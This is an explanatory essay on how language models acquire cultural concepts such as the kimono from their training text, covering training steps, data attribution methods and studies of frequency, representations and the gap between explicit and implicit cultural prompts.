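# What determines a language model's understanding of a concept: training data, developers and the limits of tracing

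## What it means for a model to learn a concept, and who takes part

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. The developer, meaning the organisation that builds the model, runs the program over an enormous body of text, the corpus, and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, the weights, to improve these estimates. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. They can usually explain what a kimono is, although nobody programmed in a definition.

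Older dialogue programs were easier to explain. The best known, ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist, and Weizenbaum (1966) described how it worked. It scanned each typed sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one and applied a rule attached to it. One rule turned "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you". It kept whatever stood between "you" and "me", then put "What makes you think I" before it and "you" after it.

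ELIZA had something like a concept of family, and a reader can inspect all of it. The script that Weizenbaum printed with the paper tags eight words as family: mother, mom, dad, father, sister, brother, wife and children. When a user typed "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother", the sentence contained three keywords, and "my" ranked above "perhaps" and "I". The first rule under "my" looks for a tagged family word later in the sentence, and ELIZA typed the first reply listed for that rule, "Tell me more about your family". The script doesn't tag "husband" as family, so a sentence about "my husband" is handled by a general rule for possessions, whose replies include "Does that suggest anything else which belongs to you". Weizenbaum considered it a merit of scripts that they show "where the programmer's understanding and command of his subject leaves off".

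ELIZA's replies can still be traced to its code and script sixty years later. A printout of the original code turned up in Weizenbaum's papers at MIT in 2021. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team got it running on an emulated IBM 7094 in December 2024, after writing several missing functions and correcting a one-character error. With the 1966 script loaded, the program closely reproduced the published conversation.

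ELIZA and a language model both depend on data. Weizenbaum stressed that an ELIZA script is itself data, separate from the program that reads it. The two systems differ in how the data come to govern the replies. Weizenbaum wrote each rule to produce a certain kind of reply. The people who wrote about kimonos in novels, shop listings and encyclopedias mostly had no language model in mind, and their sentences shaped the model's replies through a numerical training procedure, without anyone turning them into rules.

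### One training step

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "For the ceremony she wore a silk kimono." A program called the tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The model takes the tokens up to "silk" and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The training program then looks up the token that really came next, here "kimono", and computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted it:

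loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The table uses invented figures and a vocabulary of four entries.

| Next token | Probability before the step | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|
| dress | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| scarf | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| kimono (correct) | 0.10 | 0.17 |
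| anything else | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Before the step, the loss is −ln 0.10, or 2.30. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each adjustable number moved a little. For the scores, it equals the probability minus 1 for the correct token and the probability itself for every other token. A step of size 0.5 against the gradient raises the score of "kimono" by 0.45 and lowers "dress" by 0.25, "scarf" by 0.15 and the remainder by 0.05. Converting the new scores into probabilities gives the right-hand column, and the loss falls to 1.75. The remainder's probability rises slightly because its score fell less than those of "dress" and "scarf". This example changes the scores directly, whereas real training changes the weights that produce them, in much smaller steps, and averages over millions of tokens at a time.

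This procedure does not label the kimono as a garment or as Japanese. But other sentences in the corpus mention the sash that goes with it, the tea ceremony, and the rule that the left side folds over the right, and training on each of them also adjusts the weights slightly. A model has learned the concept to the extent that it predicts well in texts it has never met, including answers to questions. Learning in this sense can be uneven. A model may predict well what people wear to a wedding in Kyoto but predict poorly how the garment changed in the nineteenth century. Accurate prediction can also require learning a method. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue accurately only if it has learned long multiplication. The training step does not settle whether any of this should be called "understanding".

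*microgpt*, by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, reduces the procedure to 200 lines of Python. The program trains a model of 4,192 weights on about 32,000 first names, letter by letter. At the start the weights are random and the loss is about 3.3, the same as for blind guessing among 27 symbols. After 1,000 steps the loss is about 2.37, which means the typical probability of the correct letter has risen from under 4% to about 9%, and the model produces invented names such as "karia" and "lenne". It has learned that "q" and "u" tend to go together, though no line of the program contains that rule. Karpathy writes that the program can learn city names or short poems instead if it is given a different file, with no other change to the code.

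The code still specifies how the tokenizer splits text, how many weights there are and how they connect, how much text the model can take in at once, what counts as an error, how large each training step is and when training stops. OpenAI's model card for *gpt oss* gives exact figures for such choices, including 64 query heads (the parts that draw information from earlier tokens) in each layer and a tokenizer with 201,088 entries. It describes the pretraining data less precisely, as a text-only set of trillions of tokens, even though the data description would be more useful than those figures to someone looking for the origin of a fact about kimonos.

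### The stages of training and the people in them

Developers repeat the training step in several stages. The first and largest, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Apertus, an open model led by the Swiss institutions ETH Zürich, EPFL and CSCS, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. A shorter stage on selected text, often called mid-training, commonly follows. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports a late phase of this kind for the new version of the model, with mathematics and code raised from 15% to 41% of the text and the largest source of English web pages cut from 47.5% to 20.5%.

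Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers through the same training step just described, but with conversations instead of web pages. In preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers choose the order of the last two stages. Xu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, while the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents another fully open model, describes the reverse order.

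Many people have a hand in an answer about kimonos by the time a user reads it. Roughly in order, they are:

1. The authors of the text. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, separate these creators from the publishers and platforms that distribute their work, and note that AI companies may obtain the work without the creators' knowledge or consent.
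2. The corpus builders, who choose sources, filter them and set the proportions. For Apertus 1.5 they kept only the top tenth of one large multilingual web collection, and removed sites whose owners had opted out, even from copies made before the opt-out.
3. The designers of the tokenizer and the network.
4. The people who write or rate example answers. Apertus 1.5 trained on 3.7 million text examples at this stage, of which some 250,000 refer to the model's own identity. Stronger models wrote the step-by-step reasoning in the mixture, so a "writer" here may be another model, with a corpus and developers of its own.
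5. The writers of behaviour rules. The Apertus team publishes its rules as a charter and uses them in training.
6. Deployers and users. A company that offers the model to the public can place standing instructions, the system prompt, before every conversation. The user then decides what to ask, and in which language.

Xu and colleagues credit more than a hundred people by name. Their list covers the later groups well but cannot cover the first group, the people who wrote the trillions of words of training text.

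### Four questions that people run together

When a model gives a strange or slanted answer, people ask whether its developer is responsible. The argument that follows tends to mix four questions, even though the answer to one may not settle the others: what caused the behaviour, whether anyone can find the cause, whether anyone intended the behaviour, and whether anyone can change it.

While training Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues discarded the first stage of training for their smaller model and started again because its ability with text had declined. They identified two faults. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was twice the earlier value, and the training text was missing its high-quality English web pages, mathematics and code. The team had stored the corpus across various members' personal directories without a single list of the contents, and the launch scripts found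 only part of it. Nobody had intended to leave out the code, but the team could trace the decline because it had the scripts, the directories and the intermediate results, and could correct it by repeating the stage. The loss on text had recovered by itself while the test scores had not, so anyone watching only the loss might have missed the problem.

An outsider could not have traced the same causes. *Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes open-weight releases, where the public can download the finished model, from open-recipe releases, which also include the data or a way to rebuild them. Without the exact corpus and the order of the training examples, an independent group cannot reconstruct the original run, and most releases do not provide both. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored pretraining disclosure in 41 entries for language models and found adequate documentation of the size of the data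 in 37, the mix of subject areas in 3 and the mix of languages in 2. For a culturally specific concept, the missing information about subjects and languages matters most. If outsiders don't know what share of a corpus was Japanese, they can hardly begin to explain why the model describes kimonos as it does. None of the 14 fully reproducible entries met the language criterion either, though outsiders could download their data and measure the mix themselves.

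Having the training data is not enough to trace a model's answer to the examples that shaped it. Some methods score training examples by their contribution to an answer, such as influence functions, which estimate what would change if one example were missing. But Wührl and colleagues call attribution for language models "still largely unsolved".

Developers do not intend everything a model learns, though public debate is especially quick to make assumptions about their intentions. Xu and colleagues found that their pretrained model occasionally produced odd instructions when describing images. The source was a public dataset in which some captions still contained fragments of a prompt someone had given to a caption-writing program. The Apertus team chose the dataset but did not write the fragments. Deliberate choices can also have unwanted effects. When the team repeated a set of instruction-style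 examples five times, benchmark scores rose but safety behaviour got worse, because the model had overfitted to a small number of refusals.

Someone may be able to change a model's behaviour without knowing its cause. A deployer who dislikes vague answers about clothing can add a line to the system prompt asking for regional names, and may get them without knowing why the answers were vague. Conversely, a team may know exactly which data are missing but be unable to pay for another training run. *Puro-2B* points out that cost also limits outsiders, since small research groups often cannot afford to rerun even a pipeline they could in principle reproduce.

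### When two causes work together

Even someone with every file and unlimited computing power can have trouble working out how much of a behaviour is due to the data. The difficulty is in the arithmetic. In an invented example, a developer wants its model to name a particular local dish when users ask what people eat in a certain region. It can add text about the region to the training data, or reward specific answers over general ones in post-training. It trains four models, with neither change, each change alone, and both, and counts how often each model names the dish.

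| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 10% | 15% |
| Better data | 20% | 60% |

Together, the two changes raise the rate from 10% to 60%, a gain of 50 percentage points. If the developer improves the data first, the rate rises to 20%, so 10 points are attributed to the data and 40 to the post-training. If the developer changes the post-training first, the rate rises to 15%, and improving the data then adds the other 45 points. The same four models and measurements therefore give the data a share of either 10 or 45 points, depending on which change comes first. Either can come first, even though pretraining precedes post-training, because a developer can keep an old corpus, revise the post-training and improve the data a year later.

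The trouble is that the effect of each change depends on the other. Text about the region is of limited use to a model that has learned to answer in generalities, and rewarding specific answers does little for a model that hardly knows the dish. Separately, the changes add 10 and 5 points, so 35 points of the 50-point gain appear only when both are present. If the combined model had scored 25%, nothing would have been left over, and the data's share would have been 10 points in either order. Using ratios instead of points doesn't remove the problem here. Better data double the rate and new post-training multiplies it by 1.5, so the two together would be expected to give 30%, half of what the developer sees.

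One remedy is to average over the orders, which gives the data (10 + 45) / 2 = 27.5 points and the post-training 22.5. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of averaging for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, and Wührl and colleagues mention a version of it among the methods for crediting training data. It treats the two causes alike, and the shares add up to the total. But it splits the 35 joint points in half, and no experiment could show that half is the right fraction. The four percentages in the table are facts about four models, while the 27.5 also depends on this rule for sharing credit. The rule is sensible for dividing payment, but the 27.5 is a poor guide to what would happen if the developer changed only the data.

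Xu and colleagues trained versions of their smaller model with and without written-out reasoning in the example answers. On image tasks, the reasoning examples clearly helped when the model reasoned before answering. When it answered without reasoning first, the same examples lowered its score by 2.2 points on average, with a drop in all three repetitions of the experiment. The people who prepared the examples could not determine alone whether the examples would help, because the deployer or user chooses with each request whether the model reasons first.

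## How patterns in the training text form a concept

A single training step on the sentence about the silk kimono barely changes a model. The change lasts only if other sentences push the weights the same way, which depends on how often words appear together across the corpus.

The arithmetic is simplest at the very start of training, when a model gives every token roughly the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 1/50,000 each. By the gradient rule already described, training strengthens the link from "silk" to "kimono" by an amount proportional to 1 − 1/50,000 each time "kimono" follows "silk" in the corpus. Each time another token follows "silk", the same link weakens by an amount proportional to 1/50,000. Over the whole corpus these pushes add up to:

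link from "silk" to "kimono" ∝ P(silk) × (P(kimono after silk) − 1/50,000)

Here P(silk) is the share of all tokens that are "silk", and P(kimono after silk) is how often "kimono" follows it. If "kimono" follows "silk" 2% of the time, which is 1,000 times the rate of blind guessing, the link between them grows. A token that never follows "silk" gets a slightly negative link.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proved that, early in training, this formula approximates the output weights of a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Other weights follow looser patterns in the corpus, some depending on which words tend to appear anywhere earlier in a text and some on which words tend to follow the same preceding word. In a corpus of children's stories, shared context links "fish" to "pond", "lake" and "boat", while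 shared preceding words link "happy" to "sad" and "excited". Because "kimono" and "dress" both follow "silk", the model can link them even if they never appear on the same page.

Im and colleagues trained a small network on those stories and compared its weights with the predicted ones. After 100 passes through the data, the similarity was still above 0.7, where 1 means the two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. In Pythia-1.4B, a larger model with components the proof doesn't cover, the match was very strong early in training, then weakened as the model learned more than simple associations. Co-occurrence statistics therefore describe a concept better early in training than later.

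### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) looked for such patterns behind a model's statements about food and clothing. They used OLMo-7B because its pretraining corpus, Dolma, is publicly searchable. They prompted it with unfinished remarks such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and a matching version about clothing. For each of 110 cultures, they collected 300 completions per topic, split equally among prompts using "he", "she" and "my neighbor". A second language model extracted 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different pieces of clothing from the completions.

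Their method, MEMOED, then asks of each item whether the corpus ties it to the culture in the prompt. It starts with single documents. A page that contains both "kimono" and "Japan" may be about Japanese dress, or it may be a list of forty countries with a clothing shop at the bottom. To separate the two, MEMOED computes a signal-to-noise score:

score = log₂(mentions of the culture ÷ mentions of all other cultures)

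A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the culture appears as often as all other cultures combined. The score and the distance between the words determine whether the document counts, as in these invented cases for "kimono" and Japan.

| Mentions of Japan | Mentions of other cultures | Score | Does the document count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 | Yes, if "kimono" and Japan's name are within 2,048 tokens of each other |
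| 3 | 4 | log₂(0.75) ≈ −0.4 | Only if "kimono" is within two sentences of Japan's name |
| 2 | 5 | log₂(0.4) ≈ −1.3 | No |

The limit of 2,048 tokens is the amount of text that OLMo-7B takes in at once, so words further apart than that never appear together in a training example. The stricter rule for scores between −1 and 0 keeps documents that discuss many countries but contain a relevant passage about one of them.

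These rules miss some relevant documents and overrate some barely relevant ones. An essay on obi sashes and Kyoto tea houses adds nothing to the count if it never uses the words "Japan" or "Japanese". *LMEnt* (2025), which introduces a corpus with every mention of an entity marked, notes that string searches in general miss the same information when it is worded differently. A shop page that mentions Japan only in its postal address, however, scores very high because it names no other country.

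MEMOED next calculates a contribution score for each culture by dividing the number of documents that count for it by the number of all documents containing the item. Suppose "kimono" appears in 10,000 documents, of which 4,000 count for Japan and 100 for Korea. Japan's score is 0.40 and Korea's is 0.01. To check whether 0.40 is unusual, MEMOED calculates its z-score, which is its distance in standard deviations from the average score of all the cultures for which the model produced the item. It classifies the item as memorised for a culture if the z-score is at least 2.6. If the model had produced "kimono" for 20 cultures, and the other 19 all scored 0.01, Japan's z-score would be above 4 and the rest slightly below zero.

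"Memorised" is a label for this pattern in the documents. It doesn't mean that the model recited a passage, and MEMOED doesn't use measurements from inside the network.

Items that the model produced for only a few cultures may be unable to reach the threshold, because a z-score in a group of n cultures can't exceed √(n − 1), however unevenly the documents are distributed. For groups of up to five, Li and colleagues use a different rule, which selects the top-scoring culture if its score is above 1/110. The normal rule applies to groups of six or seven, but the maximum z-score there is about 2.2 or 2.4, so by the published formula no such item can count as memorised. Dishes that belong equally to two cultures also have difficulty passing, since each culture raises the average that the other has to exceed. If all the remaining cultures scored zero, the model would have to produce the dish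 for at least 16 cultures before both could pass.

This method classed 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing items as memorised for at least one culture. To check the results, Li and colleagues asked 257 people born in eight of the countries which items were emblematic of their own culture. Their answers agreed well with MEMOED's results for clothing (an F1 score of 0.845, where 1 is perfect) and moderately for food (0.670). Some of the disagreements are points in MEMOED's favour. For example, it classed "business suit" as memorised for Japan. Few people would call business suits emblematic of Japan, but many documents evidently discuss Japanese business suits.

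### T-shirts, borrowed kimonos and robes

The figures of 46% and 26% count each distinct item once, however often the model produced it. Counting every answer gives very different percentages. Li and colleagues sorted the remaining output into three other kinds of association, and the table gives approximate shares for all four.

| Kind of association | Food items | Food answers | Clothing items | Clothing answers |
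|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised for the culture in the prompt | 46% | 4% | 26% | 0.8% |
| Diffuse: produced for at least half of all cultures | 4% | 79% | 11% | 91% |
| Cross-culture: memorised for a different culture | counted as memorised | 11% | counted as memorised | 4% |
| Weak: a general term traced to a memorised item | 30% | 5% | 32% | 3% |

When OLMo-7B described what a neighbour was wearing, then, it named something specific to the neighbour's culture less than once in a hundred answers. Mostly it said jeans, a shirt or a sweater. Such answers aren't wrong, since people wear T-shirts nearly everywhere, but they say nothing about the culture in question. Almost all of the diffuse clothing items appear at least 1,000 times as often in Dolma as the memorised ones. The more an item outnumbered the memorised ones, the more cultures it turned up for, with a rank correlation of 0.55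 for clothing and 0.52 for food. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.)

Kimonos are the main example of cross-culture generalisation. The model had memorised them as Japanese clothing, but it also described South Koreans and some Italians, Kenyans and Salvadorans as wearing them. Li and colleagues suspect that this comes from documents about both Japan and the other country. Pages that mention kimonos, Japan and South Korea were typically about fashion, art and traditional clothing. When the other country was El Salvador, the topics included martial arts, "dell" and "laptop", which looks more like miscellaneous text from a shopping site than a cultural connection. The model mainly applied items from well-documented cultures to poorly documented ones. The more documents a culture had on a topic, the more often its memorised items appeared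 in answers about other cultures, with rank correlations of 0.76 for clothing and 0.72 for food.

When a model gives a Japanese neighbour a robe, the association is weak, because the documents don't tie "robe" to Japan strongly enough to pass the threshold. But a kimono is a kind of robe, and a model that had learned this could reasonably use the broader word. Li and colleagues tested for this connection by asking an instruction-trained version of OLMo to define each memorised item, then checking the definitions for the general terms. This is weaker evidence than the document counts because it shows that the model can describe a kimono as a robe, but not that its knowledge of kimonos produced "robe" in the original answer. A model that knew only that people wear robes might have given the same answer.

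Memorised items were also unevenly distributed. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had none. Memorised foods made up 42% of the answers about Mexican neighbours and 0% of those about Trinidadian neighbours. Cultures mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The results changed little with different sampling settings or a z-score threshold of 2, and the main correlations held in a newer version of OLMo-7B with a revised corpus. Li and colleagues did not test models from other families.

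The contribution score is a proportion, so it gives little indication of how many documents there are. If a rare garment appears in 12 documents and 9 of them are about one culture, it scores 0.75, well above the invented 0.40 for kimonos. MEMOED considers only items that the model produced, which rules out those it never learned, but it cannot measure how many documents a model needs to learn an association well.

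### What repetition leaves inside the network

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, put a number on that. They studied facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as Miles Davis, "plays the" and trumpet. While a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it holds a list of numbers for the name in one of its middle layers, and at the end it holds another list from which it predicts "trumpet". Between the two lie many layers of complicated calculation. For some relations, though, one simple formula does nearly the same job for every subject:

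o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the representation of the subject, o is the final representation that yields the object, W is a fixed table of numbers and b is a fixed list of numbers. If the same W and b map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar, the model has a linear representation of the relation "plays the instrument". For each relation, Merullo and colleagues estimated W by measuring how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, then averaging the results over eight examples.

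To test whether the model depends on this structure, the researchers used a measure called causality. They used the formula to edit the representation of Miles Davis so that it should lead to "guitar", then let the model finish its calculation. The causality score is the share of such edits that change the answer as intended, so a score of 0.9 means that nine edits in ten succeed. A high score shows that the linear structure controls the answer inside the model, but it doesn't show what in the corpus produced the structure.

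Merullo and colleagues wrote a program that searched about 2 trillion tokens of training text for some 10,000 names and terms, and counted how often a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. Across relations, the causality score in OLMo-7B had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of these co-occurrences. Counting only the subject or only the object gave weaker correlations, 0.66 and 0.59, so how often the two terms appear together matters more than how common either one is.

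Above a certain average count, causality scores were nearly always higher than 0.9. The threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (an older model with 6 billion weights) and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. For example, a relation whose pairs average 50,000 co-occurrences over the 2 trillion tokens would reach 1,000 after about 40 billion tokens, or 2% of the way through. A relation that averages 1,000 would reach it only at the end.

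A developer can't treat these numbers as the required count for each fact, since they are averages over all the pairs in a relation, from only three models. A model also doesn't always need the linear structure to answer correctly. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time when given a few examples first, although star and constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average and the causality score was just 44%. How it does this is unclear. The structure can also form while most of a model's answers are still wrong. At one point in training, the relation between a country and its food had a causality score of 65%, while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly.

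If frequency has such a clear effect on a model, it may be possible to use the model to estimate what was in an undisclosed corpus. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to predict how often a term had appeared from how well the linear formula worked for it and from the model's confidence and accuracy. On relations not used to fit it, the regression estimated the object's count to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. A regression fitted to OLMo reached 65% on GPT-J, compared with 31% for guessing the average. The gain was smaller for a regression fitted to GPT-J and tested on OLMo, which reached 49% compared with 41%.

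Individual estimates can be far off. The regression estimated 845,000 occurrences of "Portuguese" in GPT-J's corpus from the fact that Brazilians speak Portuguese, but the true count was 561,000. It estimated 5,826 occurrences of "Princess Diana" when given Prince William as her child and 131 when given Prince Harry, but the true count was 27,094. It could hardly predict co-occurrences at all, so an outsider might use it to estimate how often kimonos are mentioned in an undisclosed corpus, but not how often they are mentioned with Japan.

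### From single words to categories

A concept requires more than a link between two words. Someone who knows what a kimono is can classify it as a garment and say things about it that are true of garments in general. Researchers compare checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training, to see when such categories appear.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, did this with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that expresses the representations of several checkpoints as combinations of features from one shared list. The list had 16,384 features, only a few of which are active on any given word. Because all checkpoints share the list, a researcher can follow a single feature through training and label it based on the text that activates it most. The paper also estimates how much each feature helps the model choose the right verb form, such as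 "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. The table shows how the importance of four features in Pythia-1B is divided among three checkpoints.

| What activates the feature | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
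| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Early in training, the model relied on fragments and single words. By 4 billion tokens of training, it had a feature for people in the plural, a category that no particular string of letters identifies. More abstract features kept appearing after that, although its grammar scores had levelled off.

BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, developed in a similar way across languages. One early feature responded to main verbs in English only. Another came to respond to words for a boss in several languages, including "chief", "jefe" and "chefe". Features important for number agreement overlapped most among languages in Latin script, while Hindi and Arabic kept more features of their own. The results show that a network trained only to predict text can build categories its developers never listed. But Bayazit and colleagues studied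 grammar, and people assigned the labels by reading examples, so it doesn't follow that a model goes through the same stages in learning that a kimono is a garment.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined the output weights of Pythia models, which turn the last representation into a score for each token. It tested whether a simple classifier could use these weights to recognise broad categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals, taken from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. The categories became recognisable between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. For Pythia-1B that is roughly between 1 and 3 billion tokens, which falls between the first two checkpoints in the table.

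He and colleagues found that an early copy of Pythia-1B, given "The keys to the cabinet", gave the wrong verb "is" a higher probability than "are". When they fed the same internal representation through the finished model's output weights, "are" became more likely. The representation already contained the information needed to choose the right verb, but the early output weights could not yet use it. Bayazit and colleagues measured the importance of features by their effect on output probabilities, so some features that seem to emerge between 1 and 4 billion tokens may have existed earlier without being able to affect the answer.

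### Does frequency cause the association?

Li et al. and Merullo et al. both counted what was in a corpus and compared the counts with a finished model or its checkpoints. Neither group changed the corpus to see what would happen, so other explanations remain possible. A famous garment has more pages about it than an obscure one, but it also has clearer definitions, more varied descriptions and more text in English. Any of these might help the model, and counting alone can't separate their effects.

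Retraining a model on altered data can test whether the frequency with which a subject and object co-occur affects how well the model learns the fact connecting them. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used checkpoints of OLMo 2 to identify facts that the model first got right at a particular point in training, then repeated the stretch just before that point with altered data. When they replaced documents containing both the subject and object, such as "Paris" and "France", accuracy on those facts fell. When they moved such documents into that stretch from later in training, the model learned more of the facts early. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so co-occurrence frequency does have a causal effect on learning these facts.

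Co-occurrence is only part of the cause, however. With the co-occurrences removed, the model was still 31 to 67 percentage points more accurate than if it had always given the most common answer. Some of this accuracy may come from earlier training, which Nadkarni and colleagues did not change. But when they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, the model learned none of the targeted facts. This replaced far more of the documents, 17% to 44% instead of at most 5%, but the result still suggests that pages about Paris that never mention France contribute something. If the same is true of clothing, the essay on obi sashes that MEMOED ignores may have helped teach the model about Japan.

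Invented facts allow closer control because the corpus can't already contain them. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They added paraphrases of these facts to the pretraining data at controlled rates, up to 1,000 times per fact and language. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If real concepts follow this pattern, a hundred extra documents would improve a model's accuracy far more on a little-known garment than on the kimono.

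The benefit stayed almost entirely within one language. In a model trained on equal amounts of English and Arabic, reading a fact in one language was worth 0.9% as much as reading it in the language of the question. In a larger model, with 7 billion weights, the figure was 5.9%. Differences in grammar or script can't be the whole explanation, because the problem persisted when Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to their tokens. They did not test Japanese, but their result suggests that documents about a culture shouldn't simply be added up across languages. A large Japanese literature on kimonos may do little to help a model answer a question in English.

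Timing matters as well as quantity, because models partly forget facts between exposures. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a program that monitors a model during pretraining and adjusts how often certain fictional texts appear in its training data. The model learned the texts as a result.

Direct evidence about real cultures is scarcer. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025), a study of yokai, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folklore, cites reports from many communities that further pretraining on their own texts improves a model's cultural knowledge. Such training changes the language, topics and style of the corpus together, so it can't isolate the effect of frequency. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses tighter controls and tests cultural knowledge, values and norms, but it varies the linguistic features of fine-tuning data, not frequency.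 None of these experiments varies how often a real dish or garment appears with its culture during pretraining and then counts how often the model names it.

The closest substitute, *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026), uses an invented people, but it first examined 199 associations in existing open models, including national stereotypes such as the idea that Japanese people are hardworking. It tested whether models adjust an association to its context, for example by treating planes with strong engines as faster than planes in general and planes with broken engines as slower. Co-occurrence explained very little of this ability, with correlations of at most 0.14. This is compatible with the 0.82 that Merullo and colleagues found, because recalling a fact is a different skill from judging when a generalisation applies. The stereotype about Japanese people was among the three associations that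 both families of models handled worst.

Mun and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on children's stories, with added sentences about a fictional group, the valins, who were poor, and fictional objects, the pezzdens, which were fast. The additions always appeared once in every hundred samples, and only their wording differed. Models trained on plain repetitions of the rule kept to it in 90% of tests with irrelevant details, but raised their estimate in only 3% of tests where the context should have strengthened it. For models trained on sentences that explained when the rule did and didn't hold, the figures were 35% and 62%. A mixture of all kinds of sentences gave the best overall result, but those models still got only 51% of the comparisons right. A corpus with thousands of copies of one shop description could therefore teach a model that kimonos are Japanese without teaching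 it that a bride in Kyoto is more likely to wear one than a commuter in Tokyo.

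## Where cultural knowledge sits in the network and when it is used

A model can learn something about a culture and still leave it out of an answer. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, and the model answered green when the question mentioned Japan. Japanese people learning English often do the reverse, calling a pumpkin green but answering orange when someone asks about America.

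GPT-4o had evidently learned the fact. Counting the documents about Japanese pumpkins in its training corpus might explain how, but not why the first question didn't elicit the fact.

### The explicit–implicit gap

Veselovsky and colleagues call a prompt explicit if it names the culture, for example with "I live in Turkey", and implicit if only the language hints at it. They define the gap between the two as:

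gap = accuracy in English with the country named − accuracy in the local language without it

Most of their questions, such as whether Sergey or George is a common name "here", offer a local option and an American one. They asked each question with the options in both orders, in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali as well as English. The gap was 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and 22 with 27 billion. For Llama 3.1, it was 37 with 8 billion weights and 20 with 70 billion. The largest gap, 68 points, was in Bengali for Aya-8B, a model built to be multilingual.

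The formula changes both the language and the mention of the country, so a model could have a large gap just because its Bengali is poor. But the gap shrank sharply when the researchers put one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish, a city or the currency. The question was still in the local language, so poor language skills can't explain most of the gap. Some failures were also refusals. Without context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names, which is reasonable if it doesn't know where the user lives.

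All these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested the implicit side on 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", in 12 languages. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses on average. Coincidence would account for 26 points of that, since other countries sometimes share the American answer. The excess over coincidence ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

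In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one unprompted. In another 6.5%, it gave the American answer instead of the local one. The excess was 23 to 30 points for questions about government and language but only 7 for leisure and culture, where models tended instead to favour the most populous country that uses the language.

Post-training contributed to the American default. Assistants gave the American answer more often than the base models they came from, mainly because they listed more answers per question and tended to include the United States. The default persisted even when Mor-Lan and colleagues stated the country in the question. Among models that got more than 70% of those questions right, American answers made up a larger share of the errors in the more accurate models.

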